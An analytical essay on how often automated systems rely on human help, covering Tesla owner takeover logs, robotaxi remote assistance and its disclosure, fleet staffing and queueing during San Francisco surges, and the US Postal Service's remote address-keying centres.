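Tesla is almost absent from California's reports. Its Full Self-Driving system counts as Level 2 driver assistance, so the company doesn't have to report how often owners take over. For 2019 it reported one 12-mile autonomous trip around its Palo Alto headquarters, with no disengagements, and for 2020 it reported no testing.

Some owners log the miles they drive with the system on and the times they take over, using volunteer websites such as the FSD Community Tracker. They mark a takeover as critical if they think it prevented something dangerous, and the site calculates the average distance between critical takeovers for each software version. The logs have one advantage over the state's reports, which never recorded the version. They also cover ordinary driving in many places, on roads that no company chose for a test.

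But the people who contribute are not typical owners, and the mix of contributors can change after a new release. Suppose enthusiasts install a new version first and log one critical takeover per 1,000 miles, because they know the system well and use it where it works. Other owners log one per 250 miles with the same software. If enthusiasts drive 90% of the logged miles in the first week, the average is about 770 miles per critical takeover. Once each group drives half the logged miles, the average falls to 400, so the software seems to have become much worse even though it hasn't changed.

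Early results are also unreliable because they are based on little data. Two critical takeovers in 10,000 miles give an average of 5,000 miles per takeover, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 1,400 and 41,000. An enthusiastic post about a new version's first week may therefore reflect little more than chance.

Owners decide for themselves which takeovers are critical, and they have no simulator to show what the car would have done. One owner may brake early at a junction and record a critical takeover, while another waits and sees the car stop. Owners can also switch the system off ahead of a junction where it has failed before. The log then omits both the likely takeover and the difficult stretch of road, as with Urmson's hesitant test driver.

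These problems make it unwise to compare a Tesla average with Waymo's 19,234 miles. Waymo's figure comes from trained staff testing unfinished software and excludes takeovers that the company considers routine, whereas Tesla owners drive wherever they like and classify their own takeovers. Comparing successive Tesla versions is more reasonable if the same owners drive the same routes and log every trip. Even then, the result would describe a system with an attentive person behind the wheel, so it wouldn't show how often the car would get stuck or crash with nobody there.

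## How often driverless cars call on remote staff

California's disengagement reports never included the questions that driverless cars send to remote staff, and American robotaxi companies keep those counts private. The available evidence comes from a few figures that Cruise released under pressure in 2023, staffing numbers that Waymo published in 2026, and investigations of incidents. This evidence shows that one remote worker can support many cars, but not whether requests per mile are falling toward zero.

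### From a car's question to an answer

A Waymo car sends a request to remote staff when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help. Waymo told Senator Markey, in a letter from the same set as Interiano's, that the car may do this "even if the ADS [the driving software] can confidently proceed", so a request is weak evidence that the car was stuck.

Waymo's system passes the request to an available worker, called an agent, who is certified for that type of task. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the car is empty or clean. For harder ones, such as finding a way around an obstacle, the agent has live video from the outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. The agent can also rewind the video to see how the situation arose, according to Waymo. The agent may answer yes or no, report that a lane is closed, request that the car use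 a particular lane, or propose a path.

Waymo gives a median one-way signal delay of 0.15 seconds for its American centres and 0.25 seconds for those abroad, a small part of an exchange that takes "a matter of seconds". The car's software keeps working on the problem in the meantime and, as Waymo told Markey, usually solves it before the agent answers. If the software solved the problem first in four requests out of five, there would be five times as many requests as answers.

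When a remote agent answers, the software checks the answer against what the sensors show at that moment. In one of Waymo's examples, a car faces a truck on a narrow, blocked street. The agent suggests making room by using a private driveway, which the car would normally avoid. The software waits because a cyclist is about to cross the suggested path, then backs the car up once the way is clear. The agent then proposes a path back onto the road, and the car takes it. The agent returns to a shared pool that handles requests from the whole fleet.

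Sometimes a car loses its connection to remote staff or gets no reply. Aurora designed its trucks so that, when this happens, they make a safe manoeuvre by themselves, such as pulling off the freeway.

Other companies involve people at different points. A Motional car typically stops and sends a description of the situation with a proposed plan, which an agent approves or replaces. May Mobility's staff can approve manoeuvres outside a car's pre-approved behaviour. A company that requires permission for every unusual manoeuvre will record more interventions than one whose cars send questions only when the software's confidence is low, even if the two fleets drive equally well.

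### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

Among American robotaxi companies, Cruise came closest to having a public intervention rate, though it did not choose to disclose one. A month after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, The New York Times' *G.M.’s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023) described a large staff supporting the fleet. A passage in intercst's *Interesting GM Cruise robotaxi statistic*, a post on an investors' forum, reports 1.5 workers per vehicle and an intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. The newspaper cited two people familiar with Cruise's operations.

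Cruise objected more to how its use of remote staff was portrayed than to the reported numbers. Slashdot's *Cruise Confirms Robotaxis Rely On Human Assistance Every Four To Five Miles* reproduces Vogt's reply and a spokesperson's answers to CNBC. The spokesperson said that cars started a remote assistance session every four to five miles, that staff answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, and that Cruise had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Vogt said cars were in remote assistance for 2–4% of the time they drove without a driver.

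He also objected to treating every session as an intervention. Cars often opened a session before they were certain they needed help, and they resolved many sessions before a human looked. In many others, the human only had to confirm that the car could proceed. If half of all sessions had ended without human input, people would have intervened every eight to ten miles. Cruise did not say what share ended that way, so its session rate is an upper limit on how often staff helped.

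The two staffing figures differ by a factor of more than 20, but both can be true. Vogt believed the newspaper's figure included people who cleaned, charged and maintained the cars. Shifts could explain more of the gap if the newspaper counted everyone employed while Cruise counted only assistants on duty.

Cruise had about 200 cars in San Francisco, so 1.5 workers per vehicle would be 300 people. One remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars would mean 10 to 13 assistants on duty at a time. Covering each post day and night takes at least 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or 42 to 56 people in total. Remote assistants would then have been less than a fifth of the 300, and most of the human work would have been in depots and other support jobs.

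If Cruise's cars averaged 15 mph, they would have taken 18 minutes to drive the 4.5 miles they covered per session. By Cruise's figures, sessions took up 2–4% of that time, so each may have lasted roughly 20 to 45 seconds. An assistant responsible for 15 cars, each in a session 2% of the time, would have sessions open 30% of the time, or 80% with 20 cars at 4%. The lower end is more plausible because Vogt said Cruise had deliberately overstaffed to handle local surges.

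In September 2022, GM Authority (2022) reported that Cruise's cars relied on humans for less than 1% of driving time. If this measured the same thing as Vogt's 2–4%, the share at least doubled in about a year, while the disengagements reported by Cruise's test drivers fell from few to none. Cruise may have moved to busier streets or counted more kinds of session by 2023, so the two figures don't establish whether its cars were becoming more independent. But they show why a good disengagement record can't replace a count of remote help.

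In 2022, a year before his remark about cost, Vogt was asked whether people could be removed from the robotaxi business altogether. He said their presence reassured customers and added, "I don't know why I'd ever want to get rid of that."

Remote staff couldn't prevent the error that ended Cruise's service. Fortune (2024) describes a control room in Scottsdale, Arizona, where workers monitored the fleet around the clock. By the time a three-second video of the October 2023 collision appeared there, the car had already classified the collision as a side impact and begun to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. Waymo told Senator Markey that its own requests aren't designed to help avoid collisions in real time either. A low request rate would therefore be weak evidence of how a car behaves in an emergency.

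### Seven companies decline to give a rate

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how many remote assistance sessions they had per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions changed the car's plan. With both numbers, an outsider could calculate how often people affected the driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's summary of the replies, reports that all seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene.

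Their reasons varied. Waymo called the data a trade secret that would show competitors how fast its engineers were progressing. Nuro cited security, privacy and commercial secrecy. May Mobility wrote that its rate kept changing and that the numbers would be misleading without common standards.

May Mobility is right that comparing companies is difficult, since they send requests for different reasons. But this doesn't justify withholding a single company's figures over several years, which would be useful as long as its definition of a request stayed the same. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy, and that the public needs to know how frequent it is. That seems right, though the companies' refusals to share their figures aren't evidence of a high rate, because a company with a low and rapidly falling rate might also want to hide it from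 competitors.

Two of the letters contain claims about progress. Waymo wrote that software improvements had "materially reduced the rate of RA [remote assistance] requests per mile over time", and that it expected significant improvement to continue. It didn't say how much the rate had fallen or since when. It also wrote that requests don't grow one-for-one with mileage, but that would be true even if the rate had fallen only slightly. If mileage doubled while requests rose by 90%, for example, the rate per mile would fall by only 5%. The word "materially" suggests a larger fall, and Waymo has the data to know, but it also has a commercial interest in saying so.

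In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions helped cars get around unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, after Motional had improved its cars' lane changes and other avoidance skills, the share had fallen to about 6%.

This is a change in the mix of requests, and very different overall rates could produce it. Suppose Motional's cars made 100 requests per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten requests stayed constant, obstacles would make up 6% of the new total when that total had fallen to about 10.6, a drop of 89%. Obstacles would also make up 6% if the total stayed at 100 and the other requests rose from ten to 94. Engineers probably did solve most of the obstacle problem, but Motional's figures don't show whether its cars now need less help overall.

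Senator Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that he is also working on legislation. Requiring companies to publish the number of requests, answers and changed plans per mile would provide most of the data they have left out.

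### What 70 agents could handle

On 17 February 2026, Waymo said that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* says Waymo had previously kept such numbers confidential, and calls this one an important clue to how often the cars need help.

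There were about 43 vehicles for each agent on duty. Seventy agents supply 11,760 hours of work in a week, so the fleet drove about 340 miles per agent-hour. To get from there to a request rate, we have to guess how long a request takes and how much of the time agents are busy:

miles per handled request = 340 × seconds per request / (3,600 × share of time busy)

If agents are busy half the time and spend 30 seconds on each request, they handle 60 an hour, or one for every 6 miles that the fleet drives. If they are busy a fifth of the time and each request takes a minute, they handle 12 an hour, or one per 28 miles. Other guesses give a wider range:

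| Share of time agents are busy | Miles per request at 10 seconds each | At 30 seconds | At 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 20% | 5 | 14 | 28 |
| 5% | 19 | 57 | 113 |

Staffing levels put a rough upper limit on how often Waymo's cars request help, but they can't establish the actual rate or its trend. Even if every agent worked without a pause and spent only ten seconds on each request, the team could handle no more than about one request per mile. Staffing doesn't set a lower limit, because Waymo could keep agents on duty who had almost nothing to do.

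The table also leaves out requests that the software resolves before an agent looks at them, so cars could be sending several times as many requests as it shows.

Waymo says that an interaction typically lasts only seconds, which would let the 70 agents handle many requests. But the 70 include the Event Response Team, Waymo's most senior agents, whose tasks can take much longer and leave less time for routine questions. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Agents also spend time checking whether cars are clean, so requests for driving advice must be rarer than requests of all kinds.

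Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents for 3,000 vehicles, so people can't be driving the cars all the time, since nobody can steer 43 cars at once. A comment in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* says this ratio also proves that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without requesting human input, but the cars could still send agents frequent brief questions, as the table shows.

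The figure of 43 may also overstate Waymo's lead over Cruise. Cruise counted 15 to 20 cars per assistant during driverless operations, whereas Waymo's 3,000 vehicles include those that were charging or parked. Waymo's four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour. At an average of 25 mph, about 950 cars would be moving at a time, or 14 per agent. At 15 mph, about 1,600 would be moving, or 23 per agent. So Waymo's staffing per moving car in 2026 may have been close to Cruise's in 2023. Waymo's cars could still have needed less help than Cruise's if Waymo kept more spare staff or gave its agents more duties.

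Regulators can also set staffing ratios directly. In China, where Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run robotaxis, regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, according to the same comment, because they were concerned about traffic safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers. They have since loosened the rule. If a regulator raised the limit from three vehicles per operator to 20, a company could cut its operators per vehicle by 85% without changing its software. A rising number of vehicles per operator in China is therefore poor evidence of technical progress unless it comes with a count of requests for remote help.

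Even without regulation, the number of vehicles per agent tends to rise as a fleet grows, because a large pool of agents needs proportionally fewer spares. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models this for driverless taxis, using Cruise's 2018 disengagement reports as a stand-in for requests for help. It calculates how many agents a fleet needs to keep the chance of demand exceeding their number to one in 1,000.

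A simpler case, in which requests come independently, shows the size of the effect. If requests keep ten agents busy on average, a company needs about 20 on duty to meet the one-in-1,000 standard. With ten times the cars and the same request rate per car, 100 agents are busy on average, but about 130 are enough. The company then has ten times the cars but only 6.5 times the agents, so the number of cars per agent rises by more than half even though each car needs as much help as before.

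Waymo has grown a lot since it published its staffing figures. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial driverless service on 1 September 2026, up from six cities in February. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California that September, or about 357,000 a week. That is only a little below its February figure for the whole country, which was more than 400,000 a week.

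A new count of agents would make these figures much more informative. If Waymo announced 100 agents for eight million miles a week, miles per agent-hour would have risen 40%, from 340 to about 476. Some of that rise would come from the larger pool of agents and some perhaps from better tools, so requests per mile might have fallen by much less than the rise suggests. If agents per mile had instead gone up, Waymo might have hired early to prepare for new cities. Only a count of requests would separate these explanations.

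Any such count should also specify whether it includes miles driven without a passenger. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without one. Cars may also need help on the way to a pickup, so dividing all requests by passenger miles alone would give a rate almost twice as high as dividing them by all miles. Passengers would be present for only some of those requests.

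### Tesla's remote drivers

Besides answering questions, Tesla's remote staff can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, lock or unlock its doors, restart its systems and change its destination, according to the company's letter to Markey. If all this fails, they may drive the car themselves at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this is rare and avoids waiting for a first responder or one of its own workers to move the car. Because remote driving replaces some retrievals, Tesla's count of physical rescues could fall without any improvement in the software.

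Delay matters more for remote driving than for advice. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. Several of the seven companies gave Markey delay figures, but Tesla, the only one that allows remote driving, did not.

Tesla's remote staff matter more now that some of its cars have nobody else to intervene. Motorhead (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla began removing in-car monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026, and that its driverless cars covered nearly two million miles through September. As of late November, Tesla still couldn't offer paid driverless rides in California.

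The same newsletter, which is critical of Tesla, reviewed the crash reports that companies file with NHTSA. It found five crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi, three of them after 22 January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the operator took control. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describe no such crash.

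These crashes confirm that Tesla uses remote driving on the road, but they don't show how often, because remote drives that end safely don't produce crash reports. If operators crash once in every 100 drives, three crashes would imply about 300 drives since January, or one per 6,700 miles based on a total of two million miles. If they crash once in every 1,000 drives, it would be about 3,000 drives, or one per 670 miles. Some of the drives may have involved cars that still had monitors.

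A count based only on the official form's field for the driver would find three of the five cases of remote driving. In the other two reports, Tesla didn't mark a remote operator in that field, and only the written description mentions one.

### A wrong answer in Austin

All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo car that followed such advice.

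At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on the far side of the road.

A Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had driven past, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it passed it too. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, without a crash.

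The car in Austin had behaved correctly until it received help. Waymo says its software checks advice before acting on it, and this worked in the example of the truck on the narrow street because the sensors could detect the cyclist in the suggested path. In Austin, the software had requested the agent's help with the same fact it would have needed to check the answer. It may have had no independent reason to reject that answer, since the road ahead was clear enough to drive on. The companies' assurance that their software checks advice is therefore more convincing for physical obstacles than for the meaning of a signal.

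In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, published on 5 February, Koopman (2026) criticised Waymo's claim on its help pages that a car in autonomous mode is "responsible for its own driving at all times". Koopman objected that a car isn't really in autonomous mode when it "phones a friend". In the Austin incident, the software did all the steering and braking, but the agent's answer appears to have determined whether the car went. That answer should count as an intervention, even though nobody drove the car remotely.

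Markey's office used the case to ask whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, so the case does little to support the office's concern about Waymo's staff in the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second also seems an unlikely cause, because the bus was standing still with its stop arms out. The agent may have misread the scene, but the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

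Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update the previous month, after reports of its cars passing school buses. Austin's school district reported another case two days after the one on East Oltorf Street, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another on 25 March.

Human mistakes also affect when a company should stop sending a type of question to remote agents. Suppose the software would answer 90% of difficult questions about school buses correctly, while agents answer 98% correctly. Over 1,000 such questions, asking agents reduces the number of errors from 100 to 20. If the software later reaches 99%, it would make ten errors on its own, and following the agents' answers would raise that to 20. Waymo tracks how often its agents are correct and withdraws their certification for mistakes until they have retrained, so it should be able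 to make this comparison for each type of request.

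## What happens when many vehicles need help at once

A company that sends its cars' questions to remote staff needs someone free to answer when they arrive, and it can't work out how many people that takes from the average rate alone. Suppose a fleet makes a million requests a year and each takes an agent one minute. If the requests came at even intervals, there would be about 1.9 a minute, and two agents on duty could answer them all. If they all came on ten days of the year, there would be about 69 a minute on those days, and the company would need about 70 agents, even though the yearly intervention rate would be the same.

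### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to go, and waits at the junction until someone answers.

According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) (Waymo, 2026), the first signals went dark around noon, and for several hours the cars crossed the affected junctions without notable trouble. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests began to far exceed their normal volume. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and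 began parking its cars or returning them to depots.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The company's filing also lists 1,593 "stoppage events", almost two per car. In over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and the rest required retrieval. SFCTA reports at least 63 retrievals. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it probably mistook stops for cars, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) puts Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000.

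The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines a "stoppage event" as one in which a car has stopped and can't proceed without outside help. Companies must report each one that lasts 120 seconds or more. The clock starts when the car first stops, even if it stopped for a routine reason.

Waymo says that dark signals did not cause all 1,593 stops, and that some may have come from congestion, other people's erratic driving, or routine events such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle. That is plausible, but under the CPUC's definition a car that is only yielding to another doesn't count as stopped, so Waymo's total may include events it didn't have to report. The company gave no figure for an ordinary Saturday, so outsiders can't tell how many stops the blackout added. The 96% figure is also a poor measure of disruption, because it treats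 a car that drove on after two minutes the same as one that drove on after 40.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's own figures. The agency, which manages the city's streets and public transport, found 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Seven reports described Waymo cars blocking public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency also found at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars themselves, while Waymo knew of two.

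Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, more than two hours before the surge began, had to move a Waymo car out of the way, so the backlog of requests doesn't explain every incident.

The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait. Between roughly 3 pm and 8 pm, they called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Earlier, on 8 June 2025, five calls to the hotline totalling 38 minutes had brought no effective response.

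A yearly average would hide the fact that all 1,593 stops happened in a single day. Spread over the 61.6 million service miles that Waymo's driverless cars covered in California in the year to November 2025, they would average one per 39,000 miles.

### Why large fleets need fewer agents per car

To plan for ordinary days, a company can start from the average load, which is the number of agents that requests keep busy on average:

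average load = requests per minute × minutes per request

If cars request help independently of one another, the number of requests in progress varies around this average. Its standard deviation, a measure of the usual size of the swings, is the square root of the load. A margin of three standard deviations leaves enough agents on duty more than 99% of the time:

agents needed ≈ load + 3 × √load

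The margin grows more slowly than the load because a busy moment for one car tends to coincide with a quiet one for another. Suppose each car makes a request about once every 100 minutes and an agent needs one minute to answer it:

| | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 400 | 3,600 |
| Average load | 4 | 36 |
| Margin | 6 | 18 |
| Agents on duty | 10 | 54 |
| Cars per agent | 40 | 67 |

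The large fleet's saving in agents per car depends entirely on the requests being independent.

### When one cause stops every car

Now suppose that every car in the fleet stops and requests help at the same moment. The time needed to answer them all is

cars per agent × minutes per request

The small fleet's agents finish in 40 minutes and the large fleet's in 67. The large fleet does worse because it needed fewer agents per car on ordinary days.

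In a blackout, cars that get an answer soon reach another dark signal. Suppose each car drives for ten minutes, stops at a dark signal, and waits there until an agent has answered. In the large fleet, 360 requests a minute arrive at first, and 54 agents can answer only 54 of them. The number of stopped cars then grows like this:

| Minutes since the blackout began | Stopped cars, fleet of 400 | Stopped cars, fleet of 3,600 |
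|---|---|---|
| 5 | 118 | 1,204 |
| 10 | 190 | 1,934 |
| 20 | 259 | 2,646 |
| 30 | 285 | 2,908 |
| Eventually | 300 | 3,060 |

The queue stops growing only because stopped cars send no new requests. By then, three quarters of the small fleet is stopped, and a car there waits 29 minutes for an answer. In the large fleet, 85% of cars are stopped and the wait is 56 minutes.

With the same numbers, the large fleet's agents can handle one and a half times their usual requests. Delays are mostly short until requests pass that limit, and then the queue keeps growing. Such a limit could explain why Waymo's cars coped for five hours and then clogged junctions within an hour. At a city hearing reported by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager described a similar pattern, in which checks built up towards evening until they overloaded the remote staff. But Waymo has not published the number of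 requests, so nobody can fit the model to the event. Waymo's agents also serve all its cities from one pool, normally with about 70 people on duty, so a blackout in San Francisco could delay answers to cars elsewhere unless the company reserves some agents for them.

Real queues can be worse than this one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could create "spiraling delays" beyond those caused by a staff shortage. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, and if an agent answers the second car in a line before the first, the second still can't move and may need help again.

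The harm also depends on where cars wait. A hundred cars stopped in traffic lanes can close a district, but at the kerb they inconvenience only their passengers. Smith argues that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, may belong at Level 3 of the SAE scale instead of Level 4.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adapting them to its current scale. By the end of January 2026, it had set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It could also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at the 2 March hearing that it had also adjusted its driving software, trained its hotline staff further and created a system for handling the most urgent problems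 first.

In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo's Chinmay Jain says the company can also increase remote assistance as demand changes. That would help with a moderate surge, but in the example above, the large fleet would need roughly 400 agents within minutes to keep up with the blackout, compared with 54 on an ordinary day. Reducing requests is much more practical. If cars in a marked area made only a tenth as many, the usual staff could cope.

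The drawback is that cars cross more dark junctions without a human check. Whether that is safe depends on how often agents were catching mistakes. Waymo says its cars can confidently recognise dead signals in most contexts. If agents nearly always answered "yes", the checks added delay and very little safety, but the company hasn't said how often they answered "no".

### Later surges

The surges in help requests that followed in 2026 had other causes, so they tested how Waymo handles a surge but not whether its cars now cross intersections with dark traffic signals without help.

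On 4 July, crowds leaving a fireworks display filled the roads of San Francisco's Presidio, and dozens of Waymo cars got stuck. Some ran out of power and had to be towed. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that many people there lost mobile service. Koopman told the station that a car with no connection can't get help, and that a few dozen assistants couldn't free 100 cars at once.

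His second point depends on how long each car needs help. Seventy free agents could answer 100 one-minute questions in two minutes, but if each car needed ten minutes of guidance, 30 cars would wait ten minutes for an agent and then need ten more. Heavy traffic also trapped human drivers that night, so remote staff may have had no useful advice to give.

A lost connection had caused a larger failure in China that spring. On the evening of 31 March, between 80 and 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on main roads in Wuhan after losing contact with the company's cloud platform, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report. The cars were following a rule to stop where they were. Some drivers behind them couldn't avoid a collision, and one passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road, unable to get help through the car's emergency button or screen. More staff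 would not have solved this, because the cars couldn't reach them. A draft Chinese national standard completed in June requires cars to handle such failures with their onboard systems.

Floods were a recurring problem for Waymo. In May it stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston during severe weather, having already paused it in San Antonio (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). It had recently recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software might not stop for flooded lanes. Fixing that fault can lead to more requests in a storm, because cars that would have driven into floodwater may instead stop and need help.

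On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets across San Francisco. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). But at about 10:20 am, one of its cars was blocking one of the few passable lanes on Oak Street. A passenger in another car said it had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach support. He guessed that too many people were calling (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Waymo paused the service at around 11 am.

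Five days later, another storm and unusually high tides were forecast. This time Waymo paused its Bay Area service before the worst weather arrived, starting at 4 am on 23 November, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing service prevents a surge in requests for help because no vehicles are exposed to the storm. It is probably the right decision for the city, but it also leaves some of the hardest hours out of any per-mile intervention rate.

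### One fault or a series of them

Waymo's trouble during the December blackout can be seen as a single mistake that the company has corrected. It had kept a cautious rule from its early days that no longer suited its larger fleet. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. A company can correct that kind of mistake much faster than it can teach cars to handle thousands of rare situations, and Waymo's fix addresses the cause.

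But San Francisco had further surges in July and November, from traffic and floods. Fixing how cars respond to dark traffic signals doesn't help them on flooded streets. SFMTA argues that power cuts, communication failures and earthquakes will certainly happen, whatever the industry calls them, and wants companies to rehearse for them with the city. Each kind of disaster is rare, like the situations in the long tail, but it affects hundreds of cars within the same hour.

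The evidence from 2026 fits this second view better, but it doesn't show that the peaks are as bad as before. Witnesses and reporters counted dozens of stranded cars in July and only a few in November, far fewer than the 1,593 stops in December, but the counts aren't comparable. A better test would be stoppage events per car on the worst day of each quarter. Companies already have to give the CPUC the time, place and duration of every such event in passenger service that lasts at least two minutes. Waymo voluntarily released its December total but still claims confidentiality for the rest.

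## Products outside driving that relied on human staff

Robotaxi companies have published too little about remote help to show whether it is disappearing. Other automated services have also relied on people in the background, and a few have run long enough to show a trend. The longest record comes from the US Postal Service (USPS). Since 1994, its staff have typed in addresses that its machines couldn't read.

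### Thirty years of unreadable addresses

A sorting machine photographs each letter and tries to read the address with optical character recognition, software that reads text from images. If it succeeds, it prints a barcode for later machines to follow. If it fails, it prints an identifying tag on the back of the letter and sends the image to a remote encoding centre. A worker there, called a keyer, reads the address on a screen and types the information needed for the barcode. The plant's machines then use the tag to match the keyer's entry to the letter, as the USPS paper *Distribution Technology in the Postal Service* (2003) explains. Keying is clearly an intervention, because the machine was meant to read the address itself.

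| Year | Centres | Images a year | Staff | Addresses that machines could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | 19 billion | 32,000 | under 2% of handwritten |
| 2003 | 20 | 6 billion | 11,000 | about 80% of handwritten, 87% of all |
| 2013 | 2 | 2.4 billion | – | 98% of handwritten, 99.5% of printed |
| 2015 | 1 | 2 billion | over 1,600 | 99% of letters, 80% of packages |
| 2022 | 1 | 1.1 billion | 870 | – |
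| 2024 | 1 | 0.84 billion | over 730 | about 99% |

The image counts for 1997 and 2013 come from USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service To Close Wichita Remote Encoding Center* (2013). The rest of the handwriting and staffing figures up to 2003 come from the 2003 paper, though it gives the peak as 24 billion images. The later rows come from The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016), the letter carriers' magazine The Postal Record (2022) and USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). The yearly totals for 2022 and 2024 are daily averages multiplied by 365.

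Handwriting is the clearest example of interventions shrinking towards zero. The share that machines couldn't read fell from over 98% in 1997 to about 20% in 2003 and 2% in 2013. It fell by a little over 20% a year in both periods, with no sign of slowing.

Between 2003 and 2013, the unread share of handwriting fell by 90%, but the number of images the centres handled fell by only 60%. Some of the difference is probably due to work the centres took over from elsewhere. In 2002, USPS moved the keying of "flats", such as magazines and large envelopes, from individual plants to the centres, and it planned to send them images of packages too, so the yearly totals don't all cover the same work.

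It is hard to tell how fast the machines improved after 2013. If the unread share of handwriting had kept falling by 20% a year, it would have been below 0.2% by 2024. USPS's figure for that year, about 99% readable, implies that machines still failed on roughly 1%, but it seems to cover packages as well as letters. The figure is also rounded, so it could mean 98.5% or 99.5%, and the lower rate would leave three times as much work for people.

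### Why one centre is still open

The Salt Lake Tribune reported in 1994 that the first centre, in Salt Lake City, was expected to run for ten years. In 2013, the manager of the second-last centre called the centres a "temporary fix", and USPS said that technology had made them "virtually obsolete". The last centre was hiring in 2016 and again in 2022, and USPS's *Human Resources* listings still included it in 2026.

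John Rapp, a USPS vice president, expected more centres to close but thought they might never become obsolete, because there could always be mail that computers can't read, according to Route Fifty's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (1999).

Some envelopes leave out part of the address, and better character recognition couldn't supply it. The Postal Record mentions a child's envelope addressed to "Grandma", and another that gave only a ZIP code and a description of a yellow house across from a petrol station and next to a drugstore. A keyer forwarded the second one to the local post office in the hope that someone there would know the house.

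Packages and other difficult mail also kept the centre busy. In early 2016, computers could read 99% of letters but only about 80% of packages. As other centres closed, Salt Lake City took on their change-of-address mail and addresses from unusual places. By 2022 its staff were also processing customs declarations and labelling images to train AI.

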